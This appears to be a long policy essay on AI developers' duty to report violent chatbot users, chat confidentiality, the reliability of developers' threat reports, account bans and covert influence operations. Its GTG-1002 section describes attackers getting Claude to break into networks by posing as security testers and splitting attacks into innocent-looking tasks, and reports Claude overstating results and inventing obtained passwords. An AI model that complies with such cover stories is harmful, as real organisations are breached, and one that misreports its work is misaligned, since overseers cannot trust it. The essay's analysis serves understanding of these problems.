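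A lawsuit by a woman in California shows how easily a fragment can mislead. She alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT while stalking her, and that his account contained a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation". The legal scholar Eugene Volokh examined the court exhibits and thought the title, which sounds like a plan to kill, probably referred to the man's theories about sleep apnoea in pregnancy. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026), he acknowledges that this is guesswork, and a reviewer who saw only the title would have had even less evidence.

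The same lawsuit also contains some of the strongest allegations supporting a duty to warn. According to the complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), OpenAI's systems flagged the man in August 2025 and closed his account, but a human reviewer restored it the next day. His conversations named people he was targeting. The woman wrote to OpenAI that November, identifying herself as his victim, and the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling". She alleges that it then did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he was charged with four felonies, including communicating bomb threats. If her account is accurate, she had told OpenAI who was in danger, so the company did not have to work it out from fragments of evidence.

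Once developers open an investigation, they can also read more than fragments of a user's conversations. The court record of Van Rootselaar's conversations contains more than 29,000 messages on over 4,000 pages, far more than most therapists would write down about a patient. Only some of these messages existed in June 2025, and no company could have people read this much for every user. But reviewers could practically read further in the small number of accounts that reach a second review, which would make both missed threats and needless police visits less likely.

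The therapist's duty fits best when a user threatens a particular person. Zhou's former girlfriend could have been warned directly, just as Tarasoff could have been. The duty fits a possible mass shooting less well, because the victims could be anyone at a mall or a school. A developer can then do little except tell the police, and Tarasoff's death shows that this may not be enough.

A duty that applied only after a human reviewer had found a credible threat would avoid much of the problem of scale, since developers would not be responsible for millions of conversations that nobody had read. It would also give them a reason to review fewer conversations. Unlike therapists, who have to listen to patients to treat them, developers can run a chatbot without anyone reading what users write.

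## The case for keeping conversations confidential

Opponents of wider reporting generally accept that a developer may call the police when a user seems about to kill someone. They object to a lower threshold because the police would then investigate more people who had written something alarming but were not planning violence. OpenAI's legal team took this side in the company's 2025 internal dispute.

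The most direct public arguments came from Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026), who teaches internet law at the University of Ottawa, warned that making chatbot companies legally responsible for reporting private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage them to watch their customers more closely. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, went further, arguing that such proposals would bring private conversations under state surveillance and threaten the rights to privacy and free expression in Canada's Charter (JCCF, 2026).

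Some organizations that might seem natural allies of confidentiality have concentrated on other questions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued in December 2025 that the police should need a warrant to obtain chat logs. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) told Politico, in a remark CDT reposted, that dealing with violent users was "not an easy task" for any AI provider. Canadian privacy commissioners concluded that OpenAI had broken privacy law when it first developed ChatGPT, according to OIPC of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026). British Columbia's commissioner is also investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies, including those to the Tumbler Ridge attacker. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of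 Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is fighting an order for documents in court. Neither inquiry focuses on when a developer should call the police.

### What people tell a chatbot

The Electronic Frontier Foundation compares a chat log to a handwritten diary, giving the examples of people who ask chatbots how to get abortion pills, stay safe at a protest or escape an abusive relationship. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers calls such records a "window into the soul" in Waldvogel and De Vynck's *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*.

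Many people now confide in chatbots. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults and 64 per cent of teenagers used chatbots, and adds that many users seek emotional or mental health support. The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* cites an Australian study that found children may be more comfortable reporting sexual abuse to a chatbot than to a responsible adult.

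Patients speak freely to a doctor partly because the doctor has to keep their secrets. Christakis (2026) points out in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that a chatbot conversation is legally an ordinary record without that protection. A referral also bypasses the warrant requirement, a check that EFF considers essential. To get a warrant, police must show a judge probable cause and describe what they are looking for. When a company volunteers a conversation, no judge has considered whether the suspicion justifies the intrusion.

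Geist worries that a reporting rule would spread beyond chatbots, since most of what people write now passes through some company's servers. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he says that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and that he sees no significant difference between email and a chatbot. But a chatbot, unlike an email service, writes half of the conversation and can make a violent user worse. That gives its developer more responsibility for what happens, although it may be a better reason to fix the model's replies than to report the user.

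### When fiction and dark thoughts look like plans

A crime writer may ask how a killer would get a gun past security, and someone in despair may describe violence they would never commit. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that a vast amount of what passes through ChatGPT could suggest some kind of harm. Some of it comes from people with mental health problems, and he thinks the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of it.

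The police may be no better than reviewers at interpreting a conversation, which is a serious objection to the view that reviewers need only notice a possible danger and can leave the rest to the police. Officers can check whether a user owns a gun, but if the conversation is as unclear to them as it was to the reviewer, they may have to question the user or search a home to find out whether the danger is real.

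Developers face a similar problem with suicide risk, which a growing number of American states require companion chatbots to detect. Wrigley and Hanson write in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that no widely accepted and consistently accurate method exists outside clinical settings. Language models often recognise explicit statements about self-harm but frequently miss subtler ones. A company that lowers its threshold to catch the subtle cases will also flag more people who are in no danger.

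However, users sometimes get around a chatbot's safeguards by presenting a harmful request as fiction, so they could easily exploit a policy of trusting every story. Reviewers can look for facts outside the story, such as a recent gun purchase or the name of a real person, but even these may not show whether a user is serious. The Texas teenager uploaded a map of his actual school, and OpenAI still treated his role-play as fantasy.

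Geist accepts that, in hindsight, reporting the Tumbler Ridge attacker would have been better, but he told BetaKit that OpenAI's high standard "sounds quite reasonable". He would judge the company by whether it had a proper process and followed it.

### What a police visit can do

OpenAI warned, both in its internal debate and after the shooting, that too many referrals can distress young people and their families. A police visit can also have more serious consequences, as a case in Strasbourg shows. According to the aggregator Particle News, a 37-year-old man asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an agent of the CIA, Mossad or France's domestic intelligence service. The FBI alerted the French authorities, and RAID, a police tactical unit, arrested him on 3 April 2026. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. The man had a history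 of psychiatric problems, and after his release from custody the authorities committed him to hospital against his will.

The alarm sent armed officers to a man who may have needed a clinician, although supporters of referrals could say that it got him into treatment before he hurt anyone. Al-Sibai claims in *OpenAI Says It’s Scanning Users’ ChatGPT Conversations* that wellness checks often harm people in crisis because most police officers have no mental health training, but she cites no study.

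There is better evidence that such visits can be fatal. In 2022, the Washington Post reported that police in the United States had shot dead 178 people over three years after someone called for help on their behalf. This count does not show how risky a visit is, because it leaves out the far larger number of calls that ended without a shooting, and the calls did not come from AI companies. The newspaper's database of fatal police shootings also shows that officers kill Black Americans at more than twice the rate of white Americans. A referral threshold that seems cautious in a country where police rarely shoot anyone may therefore be dangerously low in the United States.

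Many referrals end more quietly. In the South Korean case, officers searched the man's home, decided he was harmless and left. Deputies in Florida had time to compare Zhou's conversations with his former girlfriend's screenshots before arresting him. The harm depends heavily on whom the police send and what those people have read beforehand. Opponents of wider referral therefore have a stronger case against sending armed officers because of a few messages than against all checks.

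### Whether people stop seeking help

EFF writes that without privacy protections, people "would be chilled" in using AI to learn, express themselves and seek help, but it offers no data. If EFF is right, a referral policy could make the public less safe, because someone who stops telling a chatbot about violent thoughts gets no advice to seek help, and the developer has nothing to report.

The best-known evidence for such an effect is a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, which compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures made American internet surveillance front-page news. Views fell by about a fifth. Reading about car bombs is lawful, so many of the people who stopped reading were probably innocent but nervous. But Penney studied reading under government surveillance, and people may respond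 differently when they want to confide in a chatbot that a company monitors.

The argument also depends on chatbots doing people some good. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* cites a Stanford survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty of them said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The answers are self-reported and several years old. They suggest some people would lose something valuable if they stopped confiding in a chatbot, but they don't show that fear of the police would make them stop.

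People can keep using ChatGPT for homework while avoiding anything personal, so chatbots' continued popularity doesn't refute the argument for confidentiality. Many users may also not know that referrals happen. A better test would compare how often users raised suicide, abuse or violent thoughts before and after OpenAI's policy became widely known in August 2025. Only OpenAI has the conversations needed for that comparison.

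### Altman's case for an AI privilege

A legal privilege lets people keep certain communications, such as those with a lawyer or therapist, out of court. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged on a podcast that ChatGPT users have no such protection. He has suggested that the law might cover conversations with AI as it does those with a therapist, according to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026).

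People have already learned in court that their conversations with chatbots may not be confidential. On 10 February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Claude. The defendant had used it to prepare to talk to his lawyers, as The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) reports. In December 2025 the same court ordered OpenAI, in a copyright case, to give the opposing lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, including those of people with no part in the dispute.

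Critics reply that OpenAI itself does not treat the conversations as confidential. Al-Sibai found it "bizarre" that the company cited users' privacy as a reason not to report self-harm in the same post that disclosed it was scanning their messages. A privilege could coexist with scanning, since it would restrict courts and litigants and not what the company does internally, but in practice the two conflict. The more freely a developer reserves the right to share conversations, the harder it is for users to argue that they expected confidentiality. An opinion article about the New York ruling, *AI's privacy tipping point*, notes that the chatbot's privacy policy allowed disclosure to government authorities.

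Developers also use conversations in ways that a therapist could not. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) describes a study of privacy policies, which found that six leading American companies train their models on what users type.

Even a privilege modeled on the one for therapy might not prevent referrals. Ryan Calo, co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, argues that therapists' confidentiality does not necessarily hold when harm is pending. With such a privilege, Altman would have to accept something like the duty to warn that the Tumbler Ridge families want to impose on him, but McIntyre reported that his lawyers deny in court that he has any such duty.

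A privilege could also protect developers from scrutiny. OpenAI has fought to limit the release of conversations in publishers' copyright lawsuits and in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. In therapy, the patient usually controls the privilege and can waive it. If users had the same control, someone harmed by a chatbot could still use the record as evidence, but a developer that controlled the privilege could hide its model's mistakes.

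### What opponents would accept instead

The New York University Center on Tech Policy proposes referrals only after human review, and only for threats of serious violence that are credible, specific and imminent. Under the plan, which the Social Science Research Council's *Between 998 and 911* summarises, providers would have to publish and follow a policy on violent users but would have no general duty to monitor. The requirement that a threat be specific seems stricter than OpenAI's current criteria, which can be met without a stated target, means and timing. Geist would first have companies publish their standards and yearly totals of what they pass to the authorities, and would have the government set uniform rules if those standards prove too strict.

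**Help from clinicians and crisis services.** The NYU plan suggests 988, the American suicide and crisis line, for some users in distress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already pay a startup called ThroughLine to direct users to support if they are at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or eating disorders. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that ThroughLine is exploring a similar service for violent extremism. Firstpost says this would combine a specialised chatbot for people showing early signs of extremism with referrals to real-world services. It might suit someone frightened by their own thoughts, but a user like Zhou, who said he had bought three guns, could ignore it.

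OpenAI agreed to include Canadian experts in mental health and law in the office that decides which cases go to the police, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. Their involvement might reduce mistakes, but it would not stop the company from reading the conversations.

EFF wants legislation to minimise the user data that AI companies collect, use, keep and disclose. A company can't hand over a conversation it has deleted, and thieves can't steal it. But reviewers would lose the history that helps them tell whether someone is planning harm or having a bad day. The deputy who read Zhou's conversations took the threats seriously partly because they had become more specific over time.

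On 13 May 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes chats with its AI inside hardware designed so that Meta cannot see them. Running a model on the user's device can offer similar privacy. The police can still search a user's device, which is how they often obtained the transcripts in court cases that the Washington Post reviewed, according to the Daily Herald.

Christakis, who favours this kind of design, acknowledges that a provider unable to see a conversation cannot step in to prevent harm. The model can still refuse a request or suggest a crisis line during the conversation. But if OpenAI had built ChatGPT this way, its staff could not have reviewed any conversations in June 2025 or reported Zhou.

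## Whether the threat reports can be trusted and whether bans work

Almost nobody outside an AI developer can check its threat reports, because the developer picks the cases, keeps the logs and writes the reports. It also has something to gain, since a report on a state-backed hacker makes the model look powerful and the company look responsible. Sceptics therefore suspect developers of exaggerating. They also doubt that banning accounts achieves much, even when the company has identified the right people.

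Developers publish few totals that would help readers judge the reports or the bans. OpenAI's figure of over 40 networks dates from October 2025. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* still gave that number in August 2026, although OpenAI had reported more cases since then. Readers also do not learn how many attributions investigators later abandoned.

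There are good reasons not to post the logs online. A hacker's conversations can contain stolen data, victims' names and working attack code, and other hackers would learn from them which habits gave the group away. But a developer could still show a sample to outside researchers in confidence.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it labels GTG-1002 was using Claude to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton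 of human work* said Anthropic had claimed breaches of at least 30 organisations, so some of the exaggeration came from the press.

To start an attack, an operator entered a target into a framework the hackers had built. The framework split the attack into small tasks and gave each to a copy of Claude, which ran ordinary open-source tools to map the network, look for flaws and try stolen passwords. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and each task looked legitimate by itself. A human had to approve the main steps: exploiting a flaw, using stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and choosing which data to take.

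Anthropic wrote that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude works for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop he thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI. But Anthropic doesn't define a unit of work, and its estimate that humans contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the "total effort" can hardly include building the framework. Klein said that was the hardest part of the system and that people had to do it. The percentage therefore describes only how the attacks ran after skilled people had prepared them, and is poor evidence that unskilled people could do the same.

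### What the critics said and how Anthropic answered

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators and that the hackers' techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that an organisation can use indicators to infer that the same group attacked it, if it finds the tools or attacking computers listed in a report in its own records. American and allied agencies had recently published such details about another Chinese campaign, but Anthropic's report gave readers none to search for.

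The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* makes a similar comparison with the security firm Volexity, which had reported a month earlier that a group with suspected links to China was using language models. Volexity published technical indicators and conceded that no single piece of evidence could prove the use of AI.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the company had no such evidence. But it does little for victims outside those groups, and developers publish reports partly to reach people like them.

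Other critics doubted how much Claude had done. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he refuses to believe that attackers can get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". Anthropic's explanation was that the attackers had told Claude a false story about security testing and split the attack into innocent-looking tasks. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still didn't know how often humans had intervened or which tasks ordinary tools could have done as well.

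Anthropic disclosed that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. A company interested only in advertising its model would probably have left this out. But this also means that Claude's logged report of a successful break-in is not enough to show that one happened. Anthropic says it validated the handful of break-ins it counted, and readers would have more reason to accept the number if they knew how.

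Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulation would wipe out open-source models. Meta had released open models, so it had a stake in the argument too. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to demand better evidence, but it doesn't show that the report is false. The report also included the embarrassing fact that a cover story had been enough to get Claude to attack real organisations.

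The attribution to China is harder to assess. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

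Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose owner was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. That is speculation, and a simpler explanation is that Claude may have been the best tool available to them.

### What later evidence supports

Later events have greatly weakened Tentler's doubt that attackers could get this much out of a model. Google has since described a criminal who used a group of AI agents to build and launch an operation in under six hours, and two newer models have taken over a whole simulated network in a test. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the approach used by GTG-1002. Anyone can now download frameworks such as PentAGI that reproduce much of that approach.

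But a plausible method does not prove that a particular group used it against particular victims on China's behalf. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, which gave the campaign its maximum risk score, relied on the company's own records. Anthropic may also have become less confident in the attribution. In November 2025 it had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, while the September 2026 report mentions only "a suspected state-sponsored campaign", though that wording may just be shorthand.

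Anthropic has since partly addressed its critics' concerns. Its September 2026 report includes indicators for GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, and names the group's malware. Readers can also compare its account of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks with the one Microsoft published that July.

### When the evidence comes from the operators

Operators who draft progress reports with a chatbot have a reason to boast to their superiors or clients. OpenAI faced this problem with a Chinese official who, according to *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official's use of ChatGPT* (Lyngaas, 2026), used the chatbot like a diary. OpenAI's October 2026 report contains clearer examples of such dishonesty.

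OpenAI named the Russian operation in that report Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, the invented head of a think-tank called the Social Research Center. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. CNA reported that they sometimes asked the model to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had no part in them.

Dark Clark's operators claimed, for instance, to be behind a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. They also took credit for graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Lautman writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that others had already linked both to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's operations. The claims might be lies, or they might be true because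 Dark Clark belongs to Politology. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation, but OpenAI could not determine whether the same people ran Dark Clark and Politology.

The Iranian operation, which OpenAI named Bogus Bylines, pitched articles to news outlets under seven invented names and posted comments on social media. In its internal reports, the operation measured the impact of the comments with what OpenAI called "a deceptive calculation". OpenAI found that the comments typically drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many of them from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI thinks a commercial firm ran the campaign for a client, and such a firm would have wanted to report good results to the client.

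OpenAI did not simply accept these claims, but one of them matters a great deal to its assessment of Dark Clark. The operators wrote that they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, an NPR report republished by KJZZ, the Peruvian outlet Extra covered one such event. A Polish news report about it then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera.

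Anyone can check the news coverage and the politician's response, which support the claim that a school held the event and that it caused anger in Poland, but not that Russians arranged it. The operators could have found the event in the news and taken credit for it. The schools could settle the question, because the operators reported that some schools received instructions by email and sent back photographs. A draft of the email in ChatGPT, dated before the event, would also be strong evidence that the operators arranged it.

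OpenAI has better evidence when its chatbot produced the material. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the operators used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which later circulated online. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian summary of reporting by NBC News, describes a fake recording from the protests in Bolivia in May 2026. In it, an official of the state water company supposedly said that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government issued a denial, which shows that it knew about the recording.

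### What outsiders have confirmed

Much of Bogus Bylines' work was public. The editor of the Port St. Joe Star, a small weekly in Florida, confirmed that he had run a column by "Ervin Hoskins", one of the seven invented authors. He told the Washington Post (whose article appears in Infobae's *Una campaña iraní publicó artículos falsos en medios estadounidenses reales utilizando ChatGPT*, 2026) that he did not check who the author was because the column came from PeaceVoice, a think-tank that had supplied him for years. NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in the Middle East Monitor.

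This confirms that the articles appeared and that the editors were deceived. The evidence for a link to Iran depends more on OpenAI. Its investigators saw the prompts in Persian, and it gave journalists screenshots in which Instagram placed Hoskins's account in Iran and X showed a connection through an Android app for West Asia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) notes that both accounts appeared to be suspended. Readers can no longer check the locations themselves, although the two platforms could confirm them.

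The division was similar in August 2026, when OpenAI exposed a fake research body called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website came from elsewhere on the internet. One, about migration, carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts as affiliates, and that none of them had heard of it. Outsiders could therefore establish that the institute was a sham, but only OpenAI could see that people in Russia were writing its social media posts.

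Outside researchers have also corrected OpenAI. In October 2024 the company exposed Stop News, a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain, and judged that it had reached some real audiences, largely because British websites seemed to have partnered with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to put their content on the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered the company's rating of the operation. OpenAI was willing to publish a correction that made its own discovery look less important, and other researchers could find the mistake only because the company had published the case.

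### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, who devised it in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, an American think-tank, is now principal investigator at OpenAI, which applies the scale to its own cases. The categories are public, however, so others can use them to reach a different rating.

| Category | How far the operation spread | Examples |
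|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no spread beyond it | The Chinese campaign against American tariffs, June 2026 |
| 2 | Several platforms or communities, but no significant uptake by real people | Storm-2035, an Iranian operation (low end); Stop News, after the correction; the Bogus Bylines comments |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some uptake by real people | The International Burke Institute (low end) |
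| 4 | Established media outlets | The Bogus Bylines articles |
| 5 | Politicians or other prominent people respond to it or repeat it | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A change in policy, violence or another concrete result | None that OpenAI has reported |

OpenAI has given most influence operations low ratings. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* noted that none of the five operations in the company's first influence report, in May 2024, rose above Category 2. Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI placed in Category 5, though the company cautioned that the operators' claims did not necessarily reflect what they had achieved, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*.

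The scale measures spread, not persuasion. One politician's comment can lift an operation to Category 5 even if it changes nobody's mind.

### Operators who come back

OpenAI blocks access from Russia and Iran, but the people behind Dark Clark, Bogus Bylines and the Burke Institute all reached ChatGPT through VPNs. Anyone who can get around a country-wide block would probably have little trouble getting around an account ban.

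Several operators have returned. OpenAI banned Storm-2035's accounts in August 2024, after Microsoft published information about the group. By June 2025, OpenAI was listing the operation under "recidivist influence activity". The people behind Stop News also returned within a year of being exposed, posting to websites that impersonated the same news outlets as before.

Others have used a competitor's model. The Kenyan marketer Anthropic caught had earlier returned to OpenAI's service after a ban there. In July 2026 INPACT, the organisation behind All Eyes on Wagner, found invoices for both ChatGPT and Claude linked to a man who coordinated Politology's activities in the Central African Republic. An operator who pays for two models can keep working if one company closes the account.

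The returning Stop News operators also combined models. They had ChatGPT divide a script into two-sentence pieces and write a video prompt for each, apparently for another company's video generator. OpenAI could not confirm which generator they used.

Hackers can use AI services without opening their own accounts. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

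These cases show that bans don't reliably stop determined operators, but not how often bans fail, because developers only know about the people they recognise. A developer can't tell whether someone gave up after a ban or moved to a model on a private computer.

Bans and exposure may still make an operation harder to run. VIGINUM found that Stop News used far fewer AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI published their reports, and OpenAI saw the same shift towards text. The operators apparently changed a habit that had attracted attention, but they did not stop, and they found other tools for making videos.

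### Why low reach does not show that a ban worked

Companies often report that an operation they banned had little reach. These low figures usually describe posts made while the operators still had access to the model, so the ban cannot have caused the low reach.

Nimmo gave a different explanation for weak results in 2024. Michigan Public (2024) quotes him saying that operators who can't put content in front of people "in a way that seems credible" will struggle. Stop News fits this explanation. It had little reach before the first ban, according to OpenAI's revised rating, and its main X account had only 172 followers in August 2025.

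Bogus Bylines allows a rough comparison, since the same operators used the same chatbot for both comments and articles. Almost nobody saw the comments, but the articles reached Category 4 because real outlets published them, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers. The first article appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, so the ban came too late to prevent about fifteen months of publication.

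The value of a ban also depends on what the operators used the model for. Dark Clark's local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, wrote most of the think-tank's original content, so losing ChatGPT would mainly have slowed the paperwork. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had been a shortcut for the Russians and had helped get them caught. He argued that the Iranians gained more from it because it made their English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. A ban might hurt them more, unless another model writes equally good English.

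Publication may also do things that banning ChatGPT accounts cannot, such as getting articles taken down. The Middle East Monitor and Daily Kos told the Washington Post that they had removed the fake authors' articles, although NPR found the posts on Daily Kos still up when it reported on the case. PeaceVoice tightened its AI policy after OpenAI contacted it.

### What would settle the two questions

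For GTG-1002, a victim could confirm the break-in, or Anthropic could let independent investigators compare its logs with the victims' records to check how many attacks succeeded and how often a human had to intervene. For Dark Clark, the Peruvian schools could produce the emails. More generally, developers could release indicators after a delay and publish yearly totals, including the cases they decided not to report and the attributions they withdrew. An independent audit could test whether the published cases are a fair selection.

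Measuring the effect of bans requires tracking the operators afterwards. If developers shared identifiers for the actors they ban, they could count how many return within six months and on which service. This count would miss actors who move to private models, but their websites and social media accounts often stay visible. Researchers could measure how much a banned operation posted and how large its audience was in the months before and after the ban, then compare the change with that in similar operations that kept their access. They could begin with the roughly 70 fake newsrooms of GTG-54002, whose articles are dated. If the sites kept publishing at the same rate after Anthropic closed the account used to write their articles, the ban had little effect on the operators.

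## How covert influence operations are told apart from legitimate political speech

A party worker, a lobbyist and a foreign propagandist might each ask a chatbot for fifty short posts about electricity prices and get almost identical results. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore try to judge a campaign more by who is behind it and how it works than by the opinions it spreads. Their investigators look for a hidden sponsor, invented people, or a few accounts posing as a crowd.

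Some influence operations use tactics that express no political opinion, such as faking views on social media. Anthropic traced a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The platform managed about a thousand fake X accounts, and Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Fake views make a politician look more popular than he is. Most cases are harder to judge, because the people involved also do things that honest campaigners do.

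### Where the test comes from

The test grew out of work on social networks. Camille François, then at the online network analysis company Graphika, divided online deception into three parts in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019). "Manipulative actors" knowingly set out to deceive and hide who they are. "Deceptive behaviour" covers techniques that make a small group look like a large one, such as automated accounts and paid commenters. "Harmful content" is the message itself, such as a false cure or a doctored video.

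François observed that American public debate had focused on actors, technology companies on behaviour and governments on content. She thought regulators were drawn to content because anyone can see it, whereas outsiders can rarely see who controls an account. But human rights law protects much of the speech governments consider harmful, so rules about content are the most dangerous to free expression. According to Brookings' *Camille François on COVID-19 and the ABCs of disinformation*, her framework has informed how many of the biggest technology companies deal with disinformation.

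Facebook, now Meta, began enforcing a rule against "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in 2018. In March 2019 it removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines, saying it had acted on "their behavior, not the content they posted". The people responsible had worked together and used fake accounts to misrepresent themselves. François notes that their posts also included hate speech and doctored photographs of politicians in wheelchairs. Facebook could remove the network without first ruling on those posts.

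Both parts of Meta's phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" are needed to distinguish covert operations from legitimate speech. Trade unions, churches and parties routinely coordinate their members, and a lone blogger may use a pen name without coordinating with anyone. François defends anonymity because it lets vulnerable people join important conversations. She argues that banning it would silence them and do little to stop a well-funded intelligence agency.

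Later versions of the framework added more letters. Pamment, in *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework*, included "degree" and "effect", which concern how far a campaign spread and what it changed. Like the Breakout Scale, these help to decide how serious an operation was, but not whether it was deceptive, because an operation can be deceptive even if nobody notices it.

An AI developer has less behaviour to examine than a social network because it cannot watch the accounts that publish the text. An instruction to make posts look as if ordinary citizens wrote them is good evidence of planned deception, but the developer can find it only by reading the conversation. Behaviour and content are therefore harder to separate than they were for Facebook.

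### What OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit

OpenAI prohibits deceit and impersonation, as well as "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference" and efforts to discourage people from taking part in politics. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether the support is direct or implied. A candidate's staff could therefore break the rules by mass-producing honest adverts with the candidate's name on them, so a ban for political use of ChatGPT does not imply that OpenAI found a covert operation.

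Anthropic started with a similar rule, and in June 2024 it still prohibited using Claude to promote any particular candidate, party or political position. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* replaced the broad ban on campaign and lobbying material with a ban on deceptive or disruptive uses, though users still could not target individual voters with personalised messages.

Anthropic announced another revision on 8 October 2026, which took effect on 12 November. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that the revision removed the blanket ban on personalised targeting. Campaigns may now prepare voter information in different languages, for example, but may not deceive voters or misuse their personal data. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* reports that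 Anthropic also dropped automated publishing from its list of high-risk uses.

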